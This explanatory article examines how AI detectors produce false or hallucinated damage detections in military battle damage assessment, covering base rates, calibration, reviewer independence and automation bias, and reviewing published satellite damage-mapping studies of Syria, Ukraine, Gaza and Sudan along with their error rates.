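# Automation bias and hallucinated detections in AI-assisted battle damage assessment

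## Damage assessment, detectors and how a false detection spreads

Battle damage assessment (BDA) is a military estimate of how much physical and functional damage a strike did to its target and whether the target should be struck again. Analysts draw on satellite images, drone video, footage from the weapon, intercepted messages and reports from people on the ground. Much of this work is geospatial intelligence, which is drawn from imagery and other data tied to places on the earth. A commander uses the estimate to decide whether to order another attack or turn to something else.

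Attempts to automate the analysis of overhead imagery date back to the Cold War. Pierson (2026) recounts in *Sensing the Threat* that the programs of the 1980s and 1990s performed poorly when weather, lighting or terrain changed, which reinforced analysts' belief that only a person could interpret a complex scene. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, considers today's computer vision mature but finds that American analysts still scan most imagery manually. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text, are more recent.

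A detection is a model's output indicating that a particular object or kind of damage is present at a particular place in an image. If the object or damage is not there, or is mislabeled, the detection is a false positive. A hallucinated detection is a false positive in which a generative model reports content that its input does not support. Two other mistakes can produce the same wrong report even when the detector works properly, so a better detector would not prevent them. An analyst may misread a correct detection, for instance by taking a real hole in a roof as proof that the factory below has stopped operating. The record may also be out of date, as when the software correctly locates a building that is still listed as a barracks years after the soldiers left.

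### Physical damage, functional damage and the target system

American and allied analysts divide the assessment into three parts. They usually begin with physical damage, which is how much of the structure or equipment the weapon broke. They then assess functional damage, which is whether the target can still do its job and how long a repair would take. Finally, they assess the effect on the wider target system that the target belongs to. If one span of a road bridge has fallen into the river, the physical damage is partial, but the functional damage is total until engineers lay a replacement. The effect on the enemy's supply system may still be slight if there is a ford two kilometres upstream.

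Each part requires more inference from the image than the one before. Researchers have applied machine learning to physical damage first because rubble, craters and missing roofs are visible from above. *Machine Learning (ML) to Detect Battle Damage Using Satellite Images* (Knight, 2022) briefly surveys this work. It was written in response to a 2022 inquiry to the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, a research service of the US Department of Defense, about automating the physical assessment of buildings. Most of the research it lists concerns hurricanes, earthquakes and other natural disasters, because labelled images of war damage are scarce, incomplete and possibly biased.

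### The dispute over Fordow

On 22 June 2025 American forces struck three Iranian nuclear sites, among them Fordow, an enrichment plant deep underground. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the targets. Within days the press obtained a classified early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, whose analysts were much less sure. According to Fortune (2025), they judged that Fordow's entrance had collapsed and its infrastructure was damaged, but that the underground part had survived. Deseret News (2025), citing the Associated Press, reported that they had worked primarily from satellite imagery. In a statement carried by Nextgov's *US strikes didn’t fully wipe Iran nuclear program, early intel assessment says* (2025), the agency called its assessment preliminary and "low confidence", and said it had not yet been able to review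 the sites themselves.

The White House called the assessment "flat-out wrong". Its press secretary said everyone knows what fourteen 30,000-pound bombs do when they land perfectly on their targets. That is a reason to expect heavy damage rather than an observation of it. Armed forces carry out BDA because bombs that hit their targets do not always have the effect planners expected.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, distinguished the two more carefully. Soon after the strikes, it reported visible craters at Fordow, which pointed to ground-penetrating munitions, and said that nobody, including the IAEA, could yet fully assess the damage underground. It still expected "very significant damage" because of the explosive payload and because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration. A few days later, its director general, Rafael Grossi, went further.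 In Ynetnews' *IAEA chief*, he concedes that satellite imagery alone cannot reveal the full extent of the damage but says the centrifuges are "no longer active".

Grossi's judgement and the DIA's can both be right, because the DIA's finding concerns physical damage to the underground infrastructure while Grossi's concerns function, and a hall can stand after the machines inside it have stopped spinning. The loudest dispute was over the target system, meaning how far the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme as a whole. The leaked assessment put the setback at months, according to Just Security. The Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* reports rival estimates of "many years" from Israel's atomic energy commission and one to two years from the Pentagon on 2 July. The Algemeiner's *Iranian Nuclear Program Degraded by Up to Two Years, Pentagon Says*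 (2025) noted that the Pentagon's spokesman offered no evidence for the Pentagon figure. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, deferred to the intelligence agencies on the damage. The CIA cited new intelligence from a source or method with a good record, so its case did not rest on overhead pictures alone.

Iran has kept inspectors out ever since. In November 2026 they had still not returned to any of the bombed nuclear facilities, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and the agency did not know the exact location or status of a further enrichment plant that diplomats believe lies in a bombed tunnel network at Isfahan. A perfect crater detector would not have helped, because nobody disputed the craters.

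### From the image to the closed file

Most targets are simpler than Fordow, and a detector can help assess them. The process starts with an image, and what it shows depends on the hour, the angle and any smoke or cloud. Software often compares the image with an earlier one of the same place, which is called change detection. This can introduce errors because two pictures rarely line up exactly or share the same light. Knight describes a test by a Google team that compared four neural networks on buildings damaged in the 2010 Haiti earthquake. One network used only the later picture, and another took both pictures stacked as a single input. The other two passed each picture through its own set of layers and compared the resulting abstract features, so a small misalignment mattered less. One of these, which subtracted one set of features from the other, did best of the four, with a score of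 0.832 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

A detector's training images matter as much as its design. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit built a dataset called xBD for a public competition on damage assessment, with a planned 700,000 labelled buildings in 15 countries. It covers seven types of disaster, including wildfires and floods, but not war. A network trained on flooded suburbs may still be useful for assessing a shelled town, but someone has to check how well it works there.

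The detector assigns each building a score, usually between 0 and 1. Operators choose a threshold, and every building above it is marked on the analyst's screen, often without its score. Suppose a warehouse scores 0.62 for "destroyed" against a threshold of 0.5. The screen shows the same red outline it would show for a score of 0.97. An analyst with sixty more outlines to clear mistakes a shadow for a hole in the roof and writes "probable severe damage". The summary for the command shortens this to "destroyed". Someone enters that in the database's only status field and closes the file. Nobody lied or made a large mistake, but the database now records a score barely above the threshold as a fact.

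*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, tells a similar but longer fictional story about target identification rather than damage assessment. An army uses a decision-support system, which is software that gathers data and recommends or ranks options for a human who decides. Algorithms scan satellite images for unusual activity and flag twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text. The duty translator is away, so the only translation comes from a language model. Another program rates the phone's presumed owner seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, which just meets the cut-off. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the rating. The system then writes the intelligence report, and the command quickly signs off. When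 a drone later shows people loading crates into trucks, everyone involved already assumes they know what the crates are.

Critics of military AI use the story as an illustration, and it is not evidence of how often such things happen. Its mechanism is sound, though, and Pierson, who wants far more automation soon, identifies a matching gap from inside the profession. There is little doctrine for handling confidence scores, or for how machine confidence, uncertainty and error carry through from one analytic product to the next, so an analyst who receives a confidence score of 0.62 has no agreed way of passing it on.

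### What the different errors cost

A false "destroyed" assessment closes the file on a target that still works. If the target is an air-defence radar, the next aircrew flies past it believing it has been destroyed. The error also tends to last, because nobody has a reason to order new images of a target whose file is closed.

A false report that a destroyed target still works leads to a second strike on it. That strike wastes munitions, needlessly risks an aircrew, and endangers anyone who has come to the site since the first attack, including rescuers. But it also brings new imagery, which gives analysts a chance to notice the mistake.

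A false "target present" can start an attack on something that was never a target and harm whoever is there. Damage assessment is a poor safeguard against this because the analysts who examine the site afterwards check whether the building fell, so they may record a strike that destroyed the wrong building as a success.

These costs ought to decide where the threshold sits. Let p be the probability that a target is out of action. Closing the file has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, where C is the harm of leaving a working target alone; striking again has an expected cost of p × R, where R is the harm of a needless restrike. Closing is the better choice only when

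p > C / (C + R).

If a wrong closure is four times as bad as a needless restrike, the file should stay open until p exceeds 0.8. If civilians live nearby, a needless restrike does more harm, so R rises and the threshold for closing falls. The default threshold of 0.5 in many classifiers is right only when the two errors are equally bad. The rule also assumes that p is a true probability, but a detector's score often is not, in good part because damage is rare.

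### Precision, recall and the base rate

For a detector that looks for destroyed buildings, precision is the share of its detections that are right, and recall is the share of destroyed buildings that it detects. The false-positive rate is the share of intact buildings that it wrongly marks as destroyed. People easily confuse this with the share of detections that are wrong, but the two can differ greatly, depending on the base rate, which is the share of all examined buildings that are actually destroyed.

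If 2,000 of a city's 100,000 buildings are destroyed, a detector with 90% recall finds 1,800 of them. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 intact buildings. Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flagged buildings are then destroyed, a precision of about 27%. Lowering the false-positive rate to 1% reduces the false detections to 980 and raises precision to about 65%. Reaching 90% precision would require no more than 200 false detections, a false-positive rate of about 0.2%.

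| Destroyed, of 100,000 buildings | False-positive rate | True detections | False detections | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 5% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| 40,000 | 5% | 36,000 | 3,000 | 92% |

The first and last rows describe the same detector, but the city in the last row has suffered far more damage. That difference alone changes its detections from mostly wrong to mostly right. Precision measured in one battle is therefore a poor guide to precision in the next unless the base rates are similar.

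Overall accuracy hides these errors. In the first row, the detector classifies 94,900 buildings correctly, or 94.9%, but labelling every building intact would score 98%. Counting its detections would give more than three times the real number of destroyed buildings. This is why Knight singles out a low rate of false positives "in unbalanced samples" as the feature that would make a damage classifier valuable to the Pentagon. The survey's most promising study, on six Syrian cities, achieved a ranking score above 0.9 but an average precision of just over 0.42.

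Raising the threshold makes the detector flag fewer intact buildings, but it also flags fewer ruined ones, so recall drops. The first two rows of the table both hold recall at 90%, so they describe two different detectors rather than one detector at two thresholds.

After a strike, assessors often use the software to check only the places where the weapons were supposed to land, instead of sweeping a whole city. Destruction is common at those places. Suppose 80 out of 100 are destroyed. The detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate marks 72 of those 80 as destroyed, along with one of the 20 that survived, so 72 of its 73 marks are correct. But eight of the 27 unmarked places are also destroyed, so a reading of "not destroyed" is wrong about 30% of the time. Most of the errors are therefore false reports of survival, which lead to needless restrikes, whereas most errors in a city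 sweep are false reports of destruction.

### Calibration

Analysts could allow for much of this if the score itself were trustworthy. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is right: of all the buildings to which a well-calibrated model assigns 80%, about 80% turn out to be destroyed. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort N predictions into bins by stated confidence. For each bin they take the number of predictions n, the share that proved right a, and the average stated confidence c. Then

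ECE = Σ (n / N) × |a − c|,

where the sum runs over all the bins. Suppose a model makes 100 detections. For 60 of them it states a confidence of 0.9 on average, and 45 are right, a share of 0.75; the gap is 0.15. For the other 40 it states 0.6 on average, and 22 are right, a share of 0.55; the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. On average the stated confidence misses the truth by 11 percentage points, and in this example it always errs on the side of too much confidence.

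A detector can have a low ECE and still not be useful. A model that gave every building in the city of 100,000 a 2% chance of being destroyed would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone find the destroyed buildings. ECE also averages over bins, so it can hide serious miscalibration in a handful of very confident detections, which are the ones an analyst is least likely to question.

A detector's scores can also be calibrated on its training data but wrong in a place where destruction is rarer or more common. Developers often train on balanced samples, half destroyed and half intact, because a network learns little when nearly all its examples look the same. Suppose a score of 0.9 is accurate on such a sample. The odds of destruction start at 1 to 1, and the evidence in the image raises them to 9 to 1. In a city where only 2% of buildings are destroyed, the odds start at 2 to 98.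 The same evidence raises them to 18 to 98, a probability of about 16%, but the detector still displays 0.9. An engineer who knows the new base rate can correct the score with a simple calculation, provided that destroyed buildings look the same in both places and so do intact ones. Right after a strike, however, the base rate is not yet known.

### When a second reviewer helps

The usual safeguard is for one person to check the detections and a second person to check them again. Suppose the first reviewer catches 90% of false detections. Of the 4,900 false detections in the city, 490 remain. If the second reviewer is equally good and works independently, 49 remain, or 1% of the original total.

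The multiplication is valid only if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. In that case, the second reviewer passes 10% of the false detections that the first has passed. If both rely on the same flawed source, such as an old map or a single picture in which a shadow looks just like a crater, that share can rise to 100% because the same error misleads them both. Then 490 false detections, or 10%, survive both reviews, as many as would survive one. Most real pairs fall somewhere between. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's mistakes, 5% survive.

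| Reviewers | False detections that survive, of 4,900 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One | 490 | 10% |
| Two, with half their mistakes in common | 245 | 5% |
| Two, independent | 49 | 1% |
| Two, with the same flawed source | 490 | 10% |

Even when double review works, reviewers reject some true detections. If each reviewer accepts 95% of them and a building must pass both, about 1,625 of the 1,800 remain, and recall over the whole city falls from 90% to 81%.

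The independence of two assessments depends more on their evidence than on the people who make them. Two agencies that study the same satellite pass are closer to one reviewer than to two, even if they rarely talk to each other. An intercepted phone call about the damage or an on-site inspection can also be wrong, but not because of a shadow in the satellite image. In the argument over Fordow, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cited CIA, Israeli and international reports as proof of severe damage, according to Just Security. Their agreement carries weight to the extent that each had its own evidence, but they amount to a single report if all of them reasoned from the size of the bombs.

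### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

A detector's mark on the screen can become the flawed source that two reviewers share. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish two kinds of error that it causes. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine when it is wrong, as when an analyst confirms a red outline around a building whose roof is plainly whole. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, for example by scrolling past a crater that the software did not mark. Errors of omission are especially likely in wide sweeps. In the city of 100,000 buildings, the 200 missed ruins are among 93,300 unmarked buildings that nobody has time to check.

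Kahn and colleagues take their examples from outside intelligence work. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and its driver, who was watching a film, died in the collision. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters because a faulty accounting system, which was not AI, showed money missing. The system's users accepted its errors despite substantial evidence, preferring to believe that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft. The Post Office case is the closer parallel to a damage database because there was ample time to check, yet the institution as a whole still trusted the record.

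The same study sorts the causes into three groups: the user's experience and confidence, the design of the system and its interface, and the organisation's rules and training. Time pressure and workload can make matters worse, as the three-minute review in the Airwars story dramatises. Some countermeasures follow from the reviewer arithmetic. For example, the second analyst is less likely to repeat the detector's mistakes if they see the bare image before the outline appears. This takes longer, and the detector is usually there to save time.

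People can also err in the opposite direction through algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject or discount a machine's output more than a human's of equal quality. Pierson describes something similar among imagery analysts, who treat automation as merely advisory even where models outperform people working alone. Pierson attributes this partly to analysts' anxiety about their role once machines examine imagery first, and partly to a system that holds analysts personally responsible for their judgements. Kahn and colleagues include a naval case in which bias against the automation caused the harm. Experiments differ on which tendency prevails, and the task seems to matter a great deal.

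Airwars fears that analysts will defer too readily, while Pierson complains that they defer too little. Both can be right, since a targeting cell with minutes to decide works under different conditions from an office that produces finished intelligence. But neither claim can be established without a figure for how well the detector performs where people use it. An analyst who double-checks every mark from a detector with 27% precision is not showing aversion. In the city where 92% of the marks are right, the same habit might be aversion, but it might still be prudent if a wrong mark could lead to a strike on an occupied building.

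## Satellite maps of destroyed buildings in Syria, Gaza and Ukraine

Automated maps of war damage give the best public measurements of how often a detector falsely reports destruction. Researchers make the maps for aid agencies, journalists and human rights groups, and publish their methods and error rates. The maps record only physical damage, mostly to civilian buildings.

Most of these researchers use damage labels from the UN Satellite Centre (UNOSAT) as their correct answers. UNOSAT analysts visually compare high-resolution commercial images from before and after the fighting, and mark each building they judge to be moderately damaged, severely damaged or destroyed. Computer scientists call such labels "ground truth", although nobody had checked the labels for Syria and Mariupol on the ground.

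### Scoring and filtering patches of Syrian cities

In *Monitoring War Destruction from Space*, Mueller, Hersh and colleagues (2020) set out to scan whole cities, where intact buildings far outnumber ruins. For Aleppo, they had 23 satellite images taken between 2011 and 2017, the first from June 2011, before the war damaged the city. They divided the populated area into more than 95,000 patches of 64 by 64 pixels and compared each patch in the later images with the same patch in 2011.

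UN analysts had marked damage in Aleppo on only four dates, so most of the images had no labels. The team filled the gaps by assuming that nobody rebuilt during the fighting. A patch destroyed in 2014 therefore counted as destroyed in every later image, and a patch intact in 2016 counted as intact in every earlier one. Where a patch was intact at one UN date and destroyed at the next, they discarded the images of it from between those dates. Across six cities, this produced about 2.2 million labelled images, about 45,000 of which show destruction. They used only the UN's "destroyed" category because the signs of lesser damage were not clearly and consistently visible.

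The first stage is a convolutional neural network, which passes small filters over an image to detect local patterns such as rubble or crater rims, then gives each patch a score. The team trained it on 70% of the patches and tested it on the rest. They kept all images of each location in the same set so that the network could not succeed by memorising places.

The second stage is a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs are the average and spread of the network's scores around each patch, along with scores from other dates. Destruction persists from one image to the next and tends to occur in clusters, while false alarms caused by odd lighting usually do neither, so the forest can lower a high score that is isolated.

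The network alone had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.84, meaning it had an 84% chance of scoring a random destroyed patch above a random intact one. Its average precision, which is its precision averaged over all levels of recall, was 0.82 on a test sample with equal numbers of destroyed and intact patches, but only 0.11 when the patches were in the city's real proportions. The base rate accounts for the whole drop, because only 2.8% of Aleppo's patches contained a destroyed building in September 2016.

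Filtering raised the realistic figure to 0.33 and the AUC to 0.90. At a setting that finds half of the destroyed patches, slightly fewer than 30% of the detections are right. A user who is content to find 30% of them can get precision close to 50%. The team then trained both stages on six cities together, with these results after filtering:

| City | Share of patches destroyed | Average precision, balanced sample | Average precision, real proportions |
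|---|---|---|---|
| Daraa | 1% | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Aleppo | 2% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Raqqa | 2% | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Deir ez-Zor | 3% | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Hama | 4% | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Homs | 8% | 0.96 | 0.56 |

In practice, most of the method's detections in Daraa are wrong, even though its score in the balanced column is nearly as high there as in Aleppo. The base rate does not fully explain the differences between cities, since the method does better in Hama than in Homs with half the share of destruction. But Mueller and colleagues warn that the output will be imprecise in cities with little damage and that people should verify it there.

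Two other checks did not depend on the UN's marks. In Ramouse, a district that the UN analysts had left out, predicted destruction rose sharply between June and September 2016, matching the destruction visible in the raw images. Across Aleppo, predicted destruction also rose at the places and times of 528 bombings recorded in a separate database. Both checks show that the method responds to real attacks, but neither measures how many false alarms it produces.

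The second-stage filter has two drawbacks for battle damage assessment. If a precision strike destroys one building in an otherwise intact street, low scores from the surrounding patches reduce the score of a correct detection. The filter also works better with images from later dates, which an analyst does not have the morning after a strike.

### A radar test that needs no training

In *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery*, Ballinger (2024) took a cheaper approach, using free radar images from the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites. Radar works at night and through cloud, but each pixel in these images is 10 metres across. The satellite sends out microwaves and records the strength of the echo. A standing wall and the ground in front of it form a corner that reflects a strong signal back, while rubble scatters the signal. But a large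 flat roof can return a stronger echo after it collapses.

The method asks whether a pixel's echo has changed by more than its usual variation. It takes about 30 images from the year before the war and about five from the two months after the date of interest. For each pixel it computes the mean echo m, the standard deviation s and the number of images n in each period, and combines them in a t-test. In its usual form the statistic is

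t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where 1 stands for the period before and 2 for the period after. Suppose a house returns an echo of −8 decibels on average before the war and −11 afterwards, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both periods. Then t is about −4.1, far outside what chance would normally produce. If the pixel lies in a railway station, where trains come and go and the standard deviation is 4, the same drop of 3 decibels gives only −1.6. This is how the method discounts places that are always changing.

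The satellites pass over in two directions and record two polarisations of the echo, so each pixel has four t-values. Ballinger takes the largest absolute value for each pixel, averages these values within each building's outline and marks the building as damaged if the average exceeds a threshold. Taking the largest of four values makes false alarms more likely. If an unchanged pixel has a 1% chance of exceeding a given value in one test, it has up to a 4% chance of exceeding it in at least one of four. A large t-value is also evidence only that something changed, not of what caused the change.

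To test the method, Ballinger matched UN damage marks to 633,199 building outlines in 12 cities and counted every building without a mark as undamaged. Microsoft had drawn the outlines with its own building detector, which has a precision of 95% in these regions. The results below weight each building by its area.

| City | Buildings damaged | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv | 0.9% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
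| Chernihiv | 3.3% | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Lysychansk | 7.4% | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Irpin | 11.2% | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Mosul | 11.5% | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Hostomel | 13.9% | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Sievierodonetsk | 24.3% | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Aleppo | 30.8% | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Mariupol | 31.4% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Rubizhne | 33.7% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Gaza Strip | 33.9% | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
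| Raqqa | 45.4% | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.91 |

The method separates damaged from undamaged buildings about equally well in Kharkiv and Gaza, but its precision is more than twice as high in Gaza. These figures overstate how well it would work at the start of a new war, because Ballinger picked each city's threshold using the UN damage marks for that city, which nobody would have yet. With one threshold for all 12 cities, recall was 0.73 and precision was 0.40, meaning that 60% of the building area the method marked as damaged had no UN damage mark.

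Most of these false positives were near real damage, with a median distance of 31 metres from the nearest damaged building, compared with 175 metres for buildings that the method correctly left unmarked. Ballinger reasonably regards this as a small fault in a humanitarian map, which still shows aid workers the right neighbourhood. It would be much more serious for an assessor who wants to know whether a bomb hit a depot or the house beside it. Such errors are hard to avoid because 62% of the buildings are smaller than two pixels.

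### What followed the t-test

In *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024) trained a random forest on the same free radar images, using UN damage marks from four areas of Ukraine, and tested it on 14 others. It outperformed Ballinger's method on the same test set, with an AUC of 0.81 against 0.76. At a threshold of 0.5, it found 85% of the damaged places, and 67% of its detections were correct. To reach their target precision of 90%, the team had to raise the threshold to 0.655, which reduced recall to 46.5%.

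That 90% depends on the mix of cases in the test. The published rates imply that about 35% of the test cases were damaged, whereas the team estimates that 2.7% of Ukraine's buildings, or just over 400,000, were likely damaged in the first two years of the full-scale war. The false-positive rate in the test also happened to be 2.7%. If it held for all 15 million buildings on the national map, there would be about 400,000 false detections. The map must have fewer than this, because it averages the scores over each building's outline, drops buildings that the model also flagged before the invasion, and shows little damage in the west of the country, but the test cannot show how many fewer. Dietrich and colleagues say that the method cannot confirm damage to an individual building and recommend it for deciding where to look more closely.

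A newer, more sensitive radar method, described by Racek, Zhang and colleagues in *Unsupervised detection of building destruction during war* (2025), measures coherence, which is how closely the fine structure of the radar echo matches from one satellite pass to the next. The method needs no labels and can deliver a result every 12 days. They first tried it on the 2020 explosion in Beirut's harbour, where people on site had confirmed which harbour buildings were destroyed. It marked 361 buildings as destroyed in the 12-day period that included the explosion, and an average of about 11, or 0.17% of all buildings in the area, in the other periods.

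This false-positive rate is low and cleanly measured, but it applies to a single 12-day period. False alarms add up, and over a year of such periods they could affect up to 5% of intact buildings. In central Mariupol, with the threshold carried over from Beirut, precision was about 0.80 and recall 0.43 on samples in which 1% of the buildings were destroyed. The intact examples came from before the invasion, so the test did not include the hardest cases, intact buildings next to fresh ruins.

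### Where the false detections come from

Some false detections come from image geometry. Sentinel-1 images the ground from the side, so the same street can look very different from another orbit, and steep slopes distort the picture. Optical satellites photograph the ground from above and may miss a wall that a shell has blown out. Shadows lengthen in winter, so two photographs taken six months apart can differ where nothing has happened. *Time-series satellite remote sensing reveals gradually increasing war damage*, a study that used deep learning to count damaged buildings in Gaza, lists varying illumination among the main difficulties. None of these studies counts how many of its errors came from shadow.

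The seasons also affect radar, because snow and water on a roof alter the echo, so Ballinger uses a full year of earlier images. Farmland is a bigger problem. The raw map by Dietrich and colleagues showed fields outside Chernihiv as war damage because the model had learned only from built-up areas. They removed such errors by discarding everything outside known building outlines, so the result depends on how complete and current those outlines are.

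Construction also changes a building's echo. Racek and colleagues found that their false detections in Beirut rose from about nine per period before the explosion to 13 afterwards, and they suspect the method was detecting repairs. Dietrich and colleagues always compare against 2020, so an ordinary building project from 2021 can appear as damage.

A map can correctly mark a demolished building as destroyed, and an analyst can then mistake the demolition for an attack. Demolition permits or a witness might show what happened. Older damage can also mislead analysts. If the "before" images already cover a period of fighting, as they did in Mosul, Raqqa and Aleppo, the comparison cannot cleanly separate new damage from old.

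One remedy is to train the software to recognise changes other than damage. *Changes in Gaza* (2025) introduced a set of 922 image pairs from 2023 and 2024 in which people labelled each altered area with one of six categories. Three cover damage to buildings, farmland and greenhouses. The other three cover new buildings, greenhouses and camps, which a simpler detector could easily report as damage.

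### Models trained on natural disasters

Developers often start from xBD, the Pentagon's disaster dataset, whose public competition was named xView2. As released, xBD contains about 850,000 building outlines from 19 events. Annotators gave each building one of four grades on the Joint Damage Scale:

| Grade | What the annotator looks for |
|---|---|
| No damage | No sign of water, burning, or structural or roof damage |
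| Minor damage | Missing roof pieces, visible cracks or partial burning; water around the building or volcanic flow nearby |
| Major damage | Partial collapse of a wall or roof; water or mud all around the building |
| Destroyed | Complete collapse or scorching; water or mud over part or all of the building; no building left |

Two of the grades depend partly on what surrounds the building, which makes sense in a flood. But the scale doesn't describe a small hole left by a bomb that went through the roof and exploded two floors down, and an annotator might well grade that damage as minor.

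Damage from a natural disaster also comes in clusters, since a tsunami or wildfire affects neighbouring houses in much the same way. In *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on xBD grade a building from its own appearance or from its surroundings. All nine models they examined graded between 94% and 96% of buildings correctly where most neighbours had the same grade, but missed between a third and a half of damaged buildings that stood among intact ones.

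To test whether such buildings were simply harder to recognise, the team cut 500 intact buildings out of their images, pasted each one unchanged onto open ground in a heavily damaged neighbourhood, and ran seven of the models again. Excluding floods, the models classified 73% to 87% of these intact buildings as damaged. In the opposite test, they recognised only 11% to 23% of the damaged buildings moved among intact ones. When the team erased the building and left only the ruined surroundings, the models still classified 56% to 89% of the empty sites as damaged.

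Pasting can leave traces that confuse a model, but a control test suggests that these traces did not cause the errors. A model that saw only the building and a thin rim around it called just 4% to 5% of the moved intact buildings damaged. The images therefore contained evidence that the buildings were intact, but the larger models gave more weight to the surroundings. The model with the narrow view still missed about four in ten destroyed buildings that really stood among intact ones. Guo and colleagues then added two specialised models to each of the nine, which cut the false alarms caused by ruined surroundings by 40% to 69%.

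These tests used disaster images, so applying their results to war is an inference. Guo and colleagues make the same inference, naming missile and artillery strikes among the events that damage single buildings on otherwise intact streets. If the results carry over, the model would tend to mislead targeting staff by labelling surviving buildings in shelled districts as destroyed and by missing the damage from precise strikes in quiet districts.

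A network trained on one city can perform poorly in another city of the same war. According to Ballinger, when Mueller's team trained their network on Aleppo alone, its AUC in Raqqa fell from 0.87 to 0.58, which is not much better than guessing. The t-test reached 0.77 in Raqqa with much coarser images and no training.

### Burned villages in Sudan and cratered fields in Ukraine

Recent work has moved on to other kinds of damage. Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart (2025) looked for active fires and burn scars in commercial satellite images with 3-metre pixels in *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*. Their network compresses each small tile of an image into a list of 128 numbers, and the method compares the lists from before and after an incident. They trained the network on disaster images from elsewhere without damage labels, so it learned to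 summarise how the ground looks rather than to recognise ruins. Results can be ready 24 to 30 hours after the satellite takes the image.

At five sites in and around Khartoum and El Fasher, precision ranged from 0.60 to 0.80 and recall from 0.64 to 0.83. False positives came mainly from the scars of earlier fires and from debris that looked charred. Old scars are a serious problem in a place like El Fasher, which burned repeatedly. Atwal and colleagues chose incidents that other sources had already confirmed and for which cloudless images existed, so the figures measure how well the method outlines known fires. A search of all Darfur for unreported fires would cover far more unburned ground and probably produce a larger share of false alarms. The method does not assess buildings or identify who started a fire.

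*Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (Sumyk, Kosovan and Voitsitska, 2026) used 600 image patches of farmland in the Bakhmut region, 510 with shell craters and 90 without. A classifier trained on the real images alone recognised 94% of the cratered test patches but also labelled 59% of the intact ones as bombed. About 89% of the patches it labelled as bombed were still cratered, because most of the test patches were. If one patch in ten were cratered, the same error rates would reduce that share to about 15%.

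The team then generated 334 artificial pictures of intact fields to balance the training set and reported that recognition of intact patches rose from 41% to 69%. The second figure needs caution because the test contained only 22 intact patches, and no whole number of patches out of 22 comes to 69%. The team also says that its separate scores for the quality of the artificial images are placeholders. An improvement is still plausible, because a classifier trained on few intact fields has little chance to learn what they look like. Sumyk and colleagues add that all their images come from one region and one type of satellite, and that the system cannot determine whether a field is safe to enter.

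### When the correct answers are wrong

Nearly all of the accuracy figures above compare a detector with labels that people made from satellite images. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Now you see it, Now you don't*, tested how reliable such labels are. They compared the satellite and drone grades that annotators had given 15,814 buildings on the Joint Damage Scale after three American hurricanes. The people grading the satellite images did not see the drone images. The two grades differed for 29.02% of the buildings.

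That is the lowest of four estimates. Many buildings appeared in several satellite images, and for this estimate the team always used one whose grade agreed with the drone grade, if there was one. Disagreement was 32% when they used the satellite image closest in time to the drone flight, and 36% when they used the least favourable image. Two satellite images of the same building received different grades only 7.4% of the time, so careless annotation explains little of the gap. The satellite annotators graded over 20% more buildings as undamaged than the drone annotators did.

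A detector that agreed perfectly with the satellite labels would therefore have disagreed with the drone labels on at least 29% of these buildings. Manzini and colleagues question whether a gain of ten percentage points, measured against such labels, is meaningful to a disaster agency. Recent methods differ by about one point on xBD, according to Guo and colleagues.

If annotators overlooked real damage, some of a detector's supposed false positives are correct. Ballinger suspects that this explains part of the overspill around ruined buildings, since side-looking radar may detect a broken wall that is invisible from above. Suppose a detector marks 100 buildings and 50 match the labels. If ten of the others have damage that the annotators could not see, its true precision is 60%, not 50%. Its true recall may still be lower than reported, because damage that both the annotators and the detector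 missed is left out of the calculation. A model trained on satellite labels is likely to share the annotators' blind spots, so their shared mistakes would count as correct results.

The audit included no ground inspections, so it could not show which grade was right, and hurricanes damage buildings differently from shells. The 29% counts every difference in grade, including those between minor and major damage, so a simple choice between damaged and undamaged would produce less disagreement. The satellite and drone totals for the "destroyed" grade did not differ significantly. That is somewhat reassuring for the Syria method, which used only that category, although similar totals do not prove that the annotators picked the same buildings.

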